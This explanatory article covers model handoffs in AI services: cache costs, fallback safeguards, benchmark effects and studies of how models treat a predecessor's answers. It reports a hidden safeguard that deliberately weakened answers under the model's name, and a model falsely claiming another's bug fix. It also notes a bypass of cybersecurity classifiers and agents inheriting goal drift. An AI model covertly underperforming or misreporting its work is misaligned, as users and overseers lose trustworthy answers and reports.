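The API leaves the unreadable reasoning out of a request but does not delete it from the developer's stored history. If the conversation returns to Fable, the first model, Fable can read its own earlier reasoning and what Opus wrote in the meantime.

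Suppose Fable writes turn 2 of the Lisbon conversation and notes in its hidden reasoning that it has not checked the 48-hour refund rule. Opus 4.8 writes turn 4 without access to that note and confirms the rule. When the user switches back to Fable for turn 6, Fable has the note again and might tell her to check with the hotel, although nothing about the hotel has changed since turn 4.

Reasoning from an interrupted answer is an exception. If a classifier stops Fable partway through a turn, Anthropic tells developers to drop the reasoning that came before the marker when they send the conversation back. Fable can't recover that reasoning later.

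### The cost of moving a long conversation

After a handoff, the new model also can't use the first model's cache, so it has to build its own. This costs almost nothing in a short chat, but at 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, it costs much more than generating the answer.

Readers can use Anthropic's *Pricing* to compare the cost of staying on Fable 5.1 with that of moving to Opus 4.8, assuming that the same text has the same number of tokens in both models.

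| What happens to the 100,000 tokens | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 reads its existing cache | 0.1 million × $0.25 | $0.025 |
| Opus 4.8 writes a cache that lasts five minutes | 0.1 million × $6.25 | $0.625 |
| Opus 4.8 writes a cache that lasts an hour | 0.1 million × $10 | $1.00 |
| Opus 4.8 reads an existing cache | 0.1 million × $0.50 | $0.05 |

Opus has a lower list price than Fable, but with the five-minute cache, switching to Opus raises the input cost 25-fold, from 2.5 cents to 62.5 cents. Anthropic offsets this with a fallback credit, which charges the developer as though Opus had already cached the conversation and so reduces the input cost to 5 cents. A 1,000-token answer costs another 5 cents on Fable or 2.5 cents on Opus. The whole turn therefore costs 7.5 cents on Fable, 7.5 cents on Opus with the credit, and 65 cents on Opus without it.

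The API's built-in fallback applies the credit automatically. A developer who writes the retry by hand receives a token with the refusal, a code that represents the credit, and has to return it within five minutes. The retry has to match the blocked request exactly, apart from a few settings such as the model's name. Refusals from Haiku 5.5 carry no credit.

The credit doesn't cover switching back to Fable 5.1, because Anthropic accepts it only for a request to a permitted fallback model. If Fable 5.1's cache has expired by the time the user returns, writing a new five-minute cache for 100,000 tokens costs $1.25.

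Anthropic has also started charging for some refusals. In June 2026, developers paid nothing for a request that a classifier blocked before the model produced any output. By September, Anthropic was charging for such requests if they fell under biology, AI development or the extraction of hidden reasoning. Anthropic says that charging disrupts large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it measured few false positives in those categories. Cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage are still free.

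### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described safeguards for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). In the post, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever one of these safeguards switched them to Opus 4.8. The post didn't mention a fourth safeguard, which covered requests to help develop frontier AI models.

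Anthropic described that safeguard in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document in which it reports its safety tests. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Fable would still respond to these requests, but with "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" that users couldn't see. The user would get a deliberately weakened answer under Fable's name, with no handoff to another model. Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or three in every 10,000 requests if traffic means requests.

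Anthropic's reason for hiding the safeguard appears in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can target requests more narrowly. Anthropic could therefore release the model sooner and interfere with fewer harmless requests.

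Critics protested within hours, including some who usually sided with Anthropic on safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power.

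Howard objects to the restriction itself, so making it visible doesn't answer him. Lambert objects to the secrecy, and a notice would at least have let a researcher go elsewhere for help. An engineer who gets poor advice on a training system can't tell whether the problem is hard, the model has made a mistake or the provider has weakened the answer. If the safeguard mistakenly weakens the answer to a harmless request, the engineer may waste days on the advice and has no reason to report an error. In arguing that the safeguard was narrow, Anthropic counted how many harmless requests it would affect but gave too little weight to how much harm each mistake would do.

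Anthropic backed down the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it told reporters, and apologized. It promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 every time and that API developers would get a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. The restriction remains, and Anthropic has since added a similar one to Opus 5.5.

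### How often harmless requests trigger a fallback

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, on average across all users. That figure includes both correct and mistaken fallbacks, so mistaken ones also occurred in under 5% of sessions. The rate depended on the user's work. A novelist might never see a fallback, while a virologist using Fable in its first weeks would have seen them constantly.

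Many of the mistakes are deliberate. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes dangerous requests less likely to get through, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When it defended the hidden safeguard, Anthropic had argued that visible checks have to be broad and that users get false positives as a result.

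The number of fallbacks has risen and fallen since then. The US government placed export controls on Fable 5 on June 12, after Amazon researchers found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. It returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. People asking about symptoms or lab results should see far fewer switches, but professional research in fields such as toxicology still triggers them.

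Fallbacks can greatly affect benchmark scores in the affected fields. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks in about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* reported so many refusals on biology and cybersecurity that Vals AI ran the model with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. According to The Batch, Fable scored 93.18% on the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond when Opus answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted them as failures, so Fable must have refused at least 37% of the questions. The score on Vals AI's overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

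Later models have the same problem to a smaller degree. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a score of 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. If the 23 tasks with a fallback count as failures, the score drops to 79.03%. The difference is 16 of the 267 tasks, so about 16 of the 23 succeeded despite the switch.

A change to the classifiers can also lower a model's score while its name stays the same. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* tested the July re-release on software engineering. Its score fell from 69.67% to 50.33% on finding faults from the records of running software, but by only two points on connecting systems. Mercor blames the added safeguards, and the pattern fits Anthropic's warning about debugging. The comparison can't separate the effect of refusals from that of weaker answers by another model.

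In cybersecurity, the fallback removes most of Fable 5's advantage, as intended. Anthropic reports in its system card that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 there, because the classifiers catch so many requests.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, comes closest to measuring how switching models mid-task affects the result. Its evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, many of them scientific. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. When its safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. The diverted tasks were a different set and may have been harder, so the results don't show that the handoff alone caused the gap of about five points.

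## How much does a handoff change the answers?

To isolate the effect of a handoff, a test has to give a model the same task twice, once after its own earlier answers and once after another model's. Raad Khraishi and three colleagues at the bank NatWest did this with nine models from five companies in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. In each handoff, one model wrote every answer except the last, which a second model wrote.

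Khraishi and colleagues tested all 81 ordered pairings of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. In nine pairings the same model wrote everything, which provided the baselines, and the other 72 contained a handoff.

In the first benchmark, CoQA, a model reads a passage and answers ten questions about it, many of which make sense only with the earlier ones. The last answer is scored with F1, which measures how many words the answer shares with a reference answer. In the second benchmark, Multi-IF, each conversation has three turns. Each turn adds instructions that a program can check, such as a required keyword or a length limit, and a conversation passes only if it satisfies all of them.

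For an earlier model A and a later model B, the switch effect is

average over conversations of (B's score on A's history − B's score on B's own history)

DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 0.774 on CoQA when it had written all ten answers and 0.730 when GPT-5-nano had written the first nine. The switch effect is 0.730 − 0.774 = −0.044, a loss of 4.4 points on a 100-point scale (4.5 using unrounded scores). The subtraction is done within each conversation, so a hard passage lowers both scores and its effect mostly cancels out. In the reverse handoff, GPT-5-nano's score barely changed, from 0.689 with its own history to 0.695 with DeepSeek's.

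F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of a reference answer, so a later model that picks up a wordier style can lose points without making a mistake. If the reference answer is "48 hours" and the model writes "48 hours before check-in", the answer is right, but two of its four words are extra and F1 drops to 0.67. A loss of four F1 points therefore doesn't mean four more wrong answers in every hundred.

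### How many of the changes are real

| | CoQA | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loss | −4.5 points (GPT-5-nano to DeepSeek-v3.2) | −7.6 points (GPT-5-nano to Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Largest gain | +4.2 points (Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-5-nano) | +13.1 points (Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5-nano) |
| Pairs significant at the 95% level | 16 of 72 | 18 of 72 |
| Gains and losses among those pairs | 9 gains, 7 losses | 16 gains, 2 losses |

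The largest effects of switching models are about as big as the gap between GPT-5-mini and the smaller GPT-5-nano. Without a switch, GPT-5-mini beat GPT-5-nano by 6.8 points on CoQA and 10.1 on Multi-IF.

If handoffs had no effect, about one pair in 20 would pass a 95% test by chance, or roughly 4 of 72. The actual counts are about four times that. But the 72 results are not independent, because all eight switch effects for a later model use the same baseline. Thirteen of the 16 gains on Multi-IF went to GPT-5-nano or Gemini 2.5 Flash. If one of those models happened to score low in its baseline run, it would seem to benefit from following almost any earlier model.

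About three quarters of the pairs showed no significant change on either benchmark. Some of these pairs may have real effects that 200 conversations were too few to detect. For example, GPT-5.2 scored 4.5 points lower on Multi-IF after taking over from GPT-5-mini, but the drop was not significant at the 95% level.

The gains on Multi-IF also overstate how much the later model changed. Khraishi and colleagues point out that the score partly reflects how well the earlier model followed the instructions in its own turns. The largest gain was for GPT-5-nano, which passed 33.3% of conversations alone and 46.5% after Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same rate as Sonnet alone.

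The other eight models give a rough idea of how much of that gain was due to Sonnet. On average, they scored about 4 points higher when Sonnet had written the first two answers than when GPT-5-nano had. So any model writing the last answer would probably have gained about 4 of the 13 points. The other 9 suggest that GPT-5-nano did better with a good example to continue, unless its baseline score was low by chance.

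### Predicting which pairs are risky

Khraishi and colleagues found that they could describe most of the results without treating every pair as a special case. They split each switch effect into parts:

switch effect = overall average + influence of the earlier model + susceptibility of the later model + remainder

Influence measures whether a model's history tends to help or hurt the model that comes next. Susceptibility measures whether a model tends to score better or worse when it continues another model's conversation. On CoQA, the overall average is about +0.4 points, GPT-5-nano's influence is about −1.4 and DeepSeek's susceptibility is −2.4. Adding these gives a predicted loss of about 3.4 points when DeepSeek takes over from GPT-5-nano, compared with a measured loss of 4.5.

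When fitted to all 72 pairs, the formula explains 83% of the variation between pairs on CoQA and 85% on Multi-IF. An operator would want to predict a pair that nobody has tested, so a fairer check is to predict each pair using a formula fitted only to the others. The formula then explains 70% of the variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF.

The formula is accurate enough to help choose which pairs of models to test first. A company with nine models could keep an influence score and a susceptibility score for each, 18 in all, and test in detail the pairs with the worst predicted results. It would still miss some pairs that do badly. On Multi-IF, the formula predicted that GPT-5-mini would gain 3 points when it took over from Gemini 3 Flash, but it lost half a point.

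A model's susceptibility on one kind of task barely predicts its susceptibility on another. The correlation between susceptibility on CoQA and on Multi-IF was about 0.2, compared with about 0.6 for influence. With only nine models, even 0.6 falls short of the usual threshold for significance. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better on CoQA when it took over from each of the other eight models, but on Multi-IF it lost about 2 points on average. An operator who measured susceptibility on reading questions would have learned little about how the same model takes over a conversation full of formatting rules.

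Khraishi and colleagues also recommend recording which model wrote each turn, watching the first answer after a switch, and running old conversations through a new model before an upgrade. Such a replay works for a single answer but becomes unreliable over several turns, because the user would have replied differently to a different answer. *The Replay Gap* (2026) makes this objection to tests of AI agents, where each action changes what the agent sees next. It recommends live runs that branch at the switch, although they cost far more to run.

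The switch-matrix experiment covers a narrow case. The conversations were short, the models used low reasoning effort where they had such a setting, and the only handoff came just before the last answer. Neither score measures safety, tone or promises. If the Lisbon conversation were part of CoQA, the scorer would check whether turn 4 gave the right refund rule, but not whether it contradicted turn 2.

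### Handoffs in the middle of a coding task

Coding agents are a harder test, because they may take dozens of steps and leave edited files behind. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that decide whether a fix works. It paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, and switched models at seven points in the work. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved.

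| What the later model had | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No handoff (later model did all the work) | 79.2 | 83.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| Edited files and full history | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Edited files and a summary by the earlier model | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| Edited files and a summary by the later model | 69.6 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 80.4 |
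| Edited files only | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

With the full history, Opus's solve rate was 10 points lower after Haiku than when it worked alone, and Sol's was 16 points lower after Luna. These losses are much larger than any on CoQA or Multi-IF. Haiku gained 11 points after Opus, and Luna gained 17 after Sol. Some of that gain comes from work the stronger model had already finished rather than from a change in how the weaker model behaved.

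Switching from Haiku to Opus was also poor value. It cost an average of $1.61 per problem, compared with $0.72 for Opus alone, largely because Opus had to process Haiku's long history at every step. Discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus cost $0.90, including the cost of Haiku's attempt, and solved more problems. A programmer who switches to a stronger model because the weaker one is stuck may therefore do better to start over. In the GPT pair, switching from Luna to Sol cost less than using Sol alone ($0.36 compared with $0.47), but lost most of Sol's advantage.

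Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBaton*, found the same asymmetry with other models on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer programming tasks. Kimi K3 solved 73.5% alone. When it took over from the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B with the full history, it solved 47.8% if the switch came 30% of the way through Qwen's run and 37.2% if it came at 75%. When Kimi did the first 45% and Qwen finished, the pair solved 72.6% at 61.5% lower cost, counting Qwen as free because it can run on a local computer.

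GPT-5.6 Sol was an exception, solving 73.5% of tasks after an early handoff from Qwen and 68.1% alone. The difference is only six tasks and may be chance, but a weak start evidently doesn't harm every strong model.

Li, Jiang and colleagues found that the smaller model could usually finish a task once the larger one had produced a working draft, tested it and narrowed down the remaining problem. They also asked the larger models to decide when to hand over. Kimi K3 never handed over, GLM-5.3 did on 6 of the 113 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did on all of them. A detector trained to decide when to hand over cut costs by an average of 65.9% across 11 pairs of models and mostly preserved accuracy.

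Ordinary chat can reverse the pattern. Ganz and colleagues also tested 535 tasks in which the user revealed the requirements one message at a time. Moving from Haiku to Opus recovered 86% of the quality difference between them, while moving from Opus to Haiku kept only 31%. The request was incomplete until the final message, so the later model was the first that could get it fully right. Users reveal their requirements gradually in many real conversations too. If the Lisbon user mentioned only in her last message that she was travelling with a wheelchair, the model that answered that message would matter more than the one that suggested the first hotel.

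### Summaries, notes and warnings

A service doesn't have to pass on the whole history. In the lower rows of their results, Ganz and colleagues replaced it with a summary or removed it, but always kept the edited files. With the history removed, the stronger models did better than with the full history, Opus by 3 points and Sol by 12, while the weaker models each did about 5 points worse. A history of false starts seems to hold a strong model back, while a weak model seems to benefit from seeing how a better one approached the problem.

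Summaries had smaller effects on quality and mainly saved money. A summary by Haiku reduced the cost of moving up to Opus from $1.61 to $0.75. Which model wrote the summary made no consistent difference. Stefan Heule and Jediah Katz, who work on the programming tool Cursor, similarly report in *Continually improving our agent harness* that using a more expensive model to write summaries made a negligible difference to the quality of Cursor's agent.

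Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, found that in other kinds of work, too, whether the full history or summaries work better depends on the direction of the switch. Their agents shopped online, planned trips and searched the web in a series of linked tasks. When Qwen3.5-27B took over from the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, it completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks with the full history and 29.9% with summaries. When the smaller model took over from the larger one, it completed 28.6% with the full history and 14.7% with summaries.

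Wrong answers left behind by weaker models can explain only part of the loss in performance when a stronger model takes over. When Choi and colleagues compared only runs with the same pattern of successes and failures before the switch, the effect shrank, but stronger models still generally did worse after weaker ones. The later model's tendency to copy the earlier model's way of working may explain some of the remaining loss.

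Removing the history can also waste effort. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) interrupted a Qwen model at 181 points in 75 coding tasks and had three models of similar size continue. When Qwen continued with only the files, it solved 46.4% and needed a median of 99 recorded steps. With the full record of the earlier work it solved 52.5% in 41 steps, and with a written summary 51.4% in 53 steps. The summary's gain in solved tasks over the files alone was not statistically significant, but the saving in effort was clear.

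KC and Budathoki did not test a move to a much stronger model, which may explain why their result seems to conflict with Ganz and colleagues' finding that Opus and Sol did better without the history. They also told the new model to treat the record as evidence and check it against the files. They didn't test that instruction separately, so its effect is unknown.

Telling the later model about the change is cheaper than rewriting the history. Ganz and colleagues added one message telling Opus that a different model had written the preceding work. The share of problems solved rose from 69.3% to 70.5%, and the cost rose by 5 cents per problem. They ran each problem only once, so the small improvement may be due to chance. Even if it is real, the result is still well below the 78.8% that Opus solved alone on the same problems.

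Cursor gives the later model a similar notice. Because different models use different tools to edit files, it also steers the model away from tools that appear in the history but that it doesn't have. Heule and Katz publish no measurements of either instruction's effect. They have also tried summarizing the conversation at the switch, but found that the summary could lose important details in a complex task. They generally advise users to stay with one model.

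### Switching back and forth

Most of these experiments contain a single handoff, but a router can cause many. Choi and colleagues tested repeated switches by dividing each series of tasks into four blocks and alternating between a weak and a strong model. The order mattered. When the small and large Qwen models shared a shopping task and passed on the full history, the agents completed 45.6% of the later tasks if the strong model went first and 23.5% if the weak one did.

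These figures leave out the first block, so in the strong-first order the weak model handled two of the three blocks that counted, and the score was still nearly twice as high. A good start can help because later purchases depend on earlier ones and because the later model has a better example to follow. Travel planning showed a much smaller difference, 33.1% against 29.3%.

Choi and colleagues then tried summarizing only the weak model's work, and only when the strong model takes over. The strong model's work is always passed on in full. When the weak model takes over again, it receives its own earlier work only in summary. This method scored higher than passing on the full history in all 16 combinations of models, tasks and starting order. With the two Qwen models and the weak one starting, the shopping score rose from 23.5% to 32.3%. The test has no comparison with a single model doing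 the whole series, so it doesn't show how much the switching itself lowered the scores.

Li, Jiang and colleagues warn that switching at every turn may be impractical, because a strong model would keep having to repair the weak model's mistakes. They inferred this from single handoffs and did not test repeated ones. *MTRouter* did switch repeatedly, typically about five times in its successful runs on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. A system can evidently switch models several times and still finish a task, provided that the router chooses the moments well.

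### Keeping commitments and goals

A later model can solve a problem and still ignore what the assistant has already agreed with the user. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, using 739 invented tasks that GPT-5 began and one of six other models continued. In some, the user had settled on a plan and then changed a different detail, so the later model had to update that detail but keep the plan. In others, the assistant had already changed a delivery address, and the later model should not change it again. In the Lisbon conversation, the equivalent mistake would be booking the same hotel room twice.

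With the full history, GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 57.9% of the tasks, the best result of the six models. That fell to 52.1% with structured notes on the facts, commitments and completed actions, and to 44.7% with only the most recent part of the conversation, cut to the same length as the notes. Notes are therefore useful when the history has to be shortened, but all six models did best with the full history.

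GPT-5.4 met 94.5% of the individual requirements but passed fewer than 60% of the tasks, because each task had between 8 and 17 requirements and missing one meant failing the task. The handoff may have had little to do with these failures, since the comparison doesn't show how GPT-5.4 would have done after its own earlier turns.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without an inherited history. Their agents managed a simulated hedge fund and were told to maximize profit, while messages in the simulation urged them to invest in low-emission companies. Every newer model they tested kept almost entirely to the profit goal for 30 steps when it worked alone, but the older GPT-4o-mini did not.

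Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o-mini run that had already moved away from the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. The researchers gave every model the same run, chosen because it had gone wrong, so the test shows that a later model can inherit a fault but not how often this happens in normal use.

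The wording of the system prompt mattered mainly for GPT-5-mini, which returned fully to the profit goal only when the prompt stated that it had to use the whole budget, including money already invested in other stocks. With a vaguer prompt, it left some of GPT-4o-mini's investments in place. The other models improved slightly or not at all with the clearer prompt.

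## Does the new model treat its predecessor's answers as its own?

When the Lisbon user asks about her refund in turn 3, the later model's input includes the 48-hour rule under the same "assistant" label as that model's own answers.

Training also makes the later model more likely to go along with the rule. Language models first learn to continue text, and a speaker who has stated a rule usually goes on to apply it. Three days is more than 48 hours, so the most likely continuation is that she would get a full refund. Companies then train the model to act as an assistant. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) points out that this stage typically trains the model to produce only the assistant's turns. The model learns to treat the user's messages as something to respond to.

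Models are also less critical of text in the assistant's turns. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models often rate the same work as safer or more correct when it appears in their own earlier turn than when a user presents it, though the effect is much weaker if another model actually wrote it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models missed, on average, 64.5% of errors in their own output that they could catch when the errors came from outside. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 41.4%. Adding "Wait" after the error led to more corrections, so the models had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it.

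### How earlier answers shape later ones

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, measured the influence of earlier answers by removing them from the conversation history. They took 350 real conversations from two public collections and had four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answer the users' later messages with different parts of the history. GPT-5 then compared each answer with the same model's answer given the full history. One of the researchers checked 80 of GPT-5's quality judgments and agreed with 74.

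| What the model received besides the current message | Models with about the same quality as with the full history | Models that stayed on topic about as well |
|---|---|---|
| User messages and a one-sentence summary of each answer | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the previous user message and its answer | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All user messages but no answers | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

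The earlier answers came from the collections, where GPT, Gemini and Claude models had written them, so the test was in effect a handoff, although Huang and colleagues did not set out to study one. The later models could do without most of what their predecessors had written, partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense on their own. The Lisbon user's question depends on turn 2, because without it the later model wouldn't know which hotel she had booked. A one-sentence summary with the hotel's name and the refund rule would be enough, though.

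Keeping the full answers can also do harm. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for mapping complex data, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead", another such method. The model copied a UMAP setting into the t-SNE code and introduced a bug when the old code was in its history, but it got the new code right when the old code was left out.

Huang and colleagues call this context pollution. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, they found it in 104 of 729 answers by GPT-5.2 (14.3%), across 59 of 150 conversations. Most commonly, in 39 cases, GPT-5.2 followed an earlier answer instead of the user's latest instruction. In 27 cases it repeated a false claim from an earlier answer.

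They then replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length, and the judge no longer found any of the problems in the three most common categories. This rules out the length of the history alone as the cause. But a model can't repeat a false fact that is no longer in its input, so this result was almost certain.

Context pollution can pass from one model to the next because it depends on what is in the history, not on who wrote it. If the earlier model got the Lisbon refund rule wrong, the later model receives the wrong rule, even if it would have given the right one in a fresh conversation. A provider that tests its new model only on fresh conversations will miss this kind of error. Models also repeat their own mistakes, but Huang and colleagues did not measure whether they repeat another model's mistakes more or less often.

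### Can a model recognize its own writing?

A later model could treat inherited answers with more caution if it recognized them as another model's work. G. and Lindsey found signs of such recognition in how confidently models predict text. They measured this with entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability across the possible next tokens. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens have half each. Each of five models read its own answers to 20 prompts and the other four models' answers to the same prompts. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. In a comparison across sizes, the difference was close to zero for models with about 2 billion weights and between 0.1 and 0.4 for those with about 70 billion.

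After a handoff, a large model is probably a little less sure of what comes next than it would be after its own answers, but it may not be able to tell the user so. When G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B to report whether someone had inserted the start of its answer, the model relied on a different internal mechanism.

In that experiment, the researchers prompted the model to think of a food and began its answer with "Haggis is". The model reported the insertion. When they replaced its stored internal values for the prompt with values from a prompt about haggis, it no longer reported the insertion. The model was apparently comparing the answer with the topic it would have chosen. If the same holds after a handoff, a later model might notice that a Lisbon hotel recommendation was not its own, but only if it would have recommended a different hotel.

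In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) asked up to 21 models whether they had written a text. Accuracy depended heavily on the format. Models did best when a user's message showed them two texts side by side, and worse when a single answer appeared in the assistant's turn, which is how a later model sees its predecessor's work. In that format, after an adjustment for differences in ability, each of the 12 models scored within five percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing.

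The models tended to claim whichever text they thought was better. They almost always picked their own text correctly when the other came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a much stronger one. So if asked about authorship after a handoff, a strong model will lean towards disowning a weaker predecessor's answers, and a weak model will lean towards claiming a stronger predecessor's.

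*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference among models for their own text and cites an earlier test of ten models that found no consistent self-recognition.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports a more positive result. Llama-3.1-70B gave a probability of 85% to 88% that it had written its own one-sentence news summaries, and close to zero for summaries by people. But when G. told the same model to write as a librarian or a pirate, it gave a probability of 89% that it had written the librarian's summaries and only 5% for the pirate's. It also claimed to have written summaries by the version of Llama that had not yet been trained as an assistant. The model seems to recognize text that sounds like the assistant, rather than text it wrote itself. If a provider gives two models the same voice, the later one may have no way to tell their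 answers apart. G. tested only one model, with about 30 summaries of each kind.

Training can also change which text a model claims as its own. St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim answers written by a Qwen model, and it still did so when asked in formats that the training had not covered. A provider could presumably use similar training to make a new model claim its predecessor's answers, with or without teaching it to agree with them.

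### Noticing an inserted answer

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested whether models notice when someone has inserted or edited an assistant turn. In one experiment, they replaced a single assistant message in a conversation, usually with text from another model, and asked 14 models how likely it was that the message came from a different source.

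The score is the chance that a model finds a randomly chosen replaced message more suspicious than a randomly chosen original one, so guessing gives 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80%, GPT-5.2 66% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 59%. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 34%, so it usually found the originals more suspicious.

The researchers then gave the models the same conversations and asked them only to continue. Every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its answers. Claude Sonnet 4 had been certain that a passage about a software tool did not belong in an unrelated conversation, but it ignored the passage without comment when it continued that conversation. In another case, it had given an 85% chance that a formal, structured answer in an otherwise casual chat came from elsewhere, but it copied the formal style when it continued the chat.

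A real handoff is probably harder to notice than these insertions. In the experiment, the replaced message stood out because the other assistant messages all came from a single source. If one model wrote every assistant turn before a handoff, there is no such contrast among them.

Accuracy also depends on how the question is worded. In another test, Wang and colleagues showed models complete records of coding tasks and asked whether they had written the assistant's messages. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 52.7% of the time when the question did not mention that someone could have inserted text, and 86.3% when it explained how insertion works and what signs to look for. Both figures weight the model's own work and other models' work equally, so guessing would again score 50%. A user who just asks "did you write that?" does not give the model this explanation.

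Even a correct answer about who wrote earlier text may rest on the wrong clue. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes pointed to hidden formatting tags that the test software had added by accident. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed Claude Sonnet 4.5's successful bug fix as its own and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Some models, including Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim coding work as their own when it had succeeded.

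### When the user asks "Are you sure?"

Conversation researchers use the term "repair" for attempts to sort out a problem, such as a user challenging an answer they doubt. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, studied how five models respond to such challenges, using 2,511 math problems with a solution and 2,600 without one. After each answer they tried three challenges: "Are you sure?", a version that repeated the model's answer, and "Shouldn't it be 36?", where 36 was always wrong.

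The table covers the problems that had a solution. The ranges show how the results varied between the three challenges.

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1–92.2% | Up to 62.1% |

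GPT-4o kept nearly every answer, right or wrong. DeepSeek corrected most of its mistakes but also dropped many right answers. Claude looks like the best compromise here, though it had only about 50 wrong answers to correct. On problems with no solution, Claude was easy to mislead, and when a challenge suggested the answer 36, it gave that answer 1,127 times. GPT-4o was no more likely to answer 36 after that challenge than after the other two.

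The exact figures for DeepSeek and Mistral are doubtful. The paper's appendix gives their overall accuracies after a challenge as 37% and 40%, which are too low to be consistent with the shares of right answers they kept. Still, both models gave up right answers far more often than the other three on either set of figures.

A user therefore learns little when GPT-4o stands by an answer. When challenged, it kept about 99% of its right answers and 72% of its wrong ones, so it was only about 1.4 times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one. A user who thought an answer had an 80% chance of being right should raise that only to about 85% after GPT-4o stands by it. A change of answer is much more informative, since GPT-4o changed fewer than 1% of its right answers and more than a quarter of its wrong ones, although the new answer was usually wrong too.

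Lachenmaier and colleagues challenged each model only about its own answers, so their results don't show how firmly a model defends an answer it has inherited. They do show that a handoff can change how much a user learns by challenging an answer. If the Lisbon service moved from a model like DeepSeek to one like GPT-4o, "Are you sure?" would be more likely to get a firm yes, even though nobody had checked the refund rule in the meantime.

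### Four outcomes after a handoff

Suppose the later model, without seeing the earlier answer, would have said that the hotel requires seven days' notice. It can respond to its predecessor's 48-hour rule in four ways.

| Outcome | What turn 4 might say | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Silent agreement | "Yes, with three days' notice you get a full refund." | Measured in tests with inherited or inserted answers |
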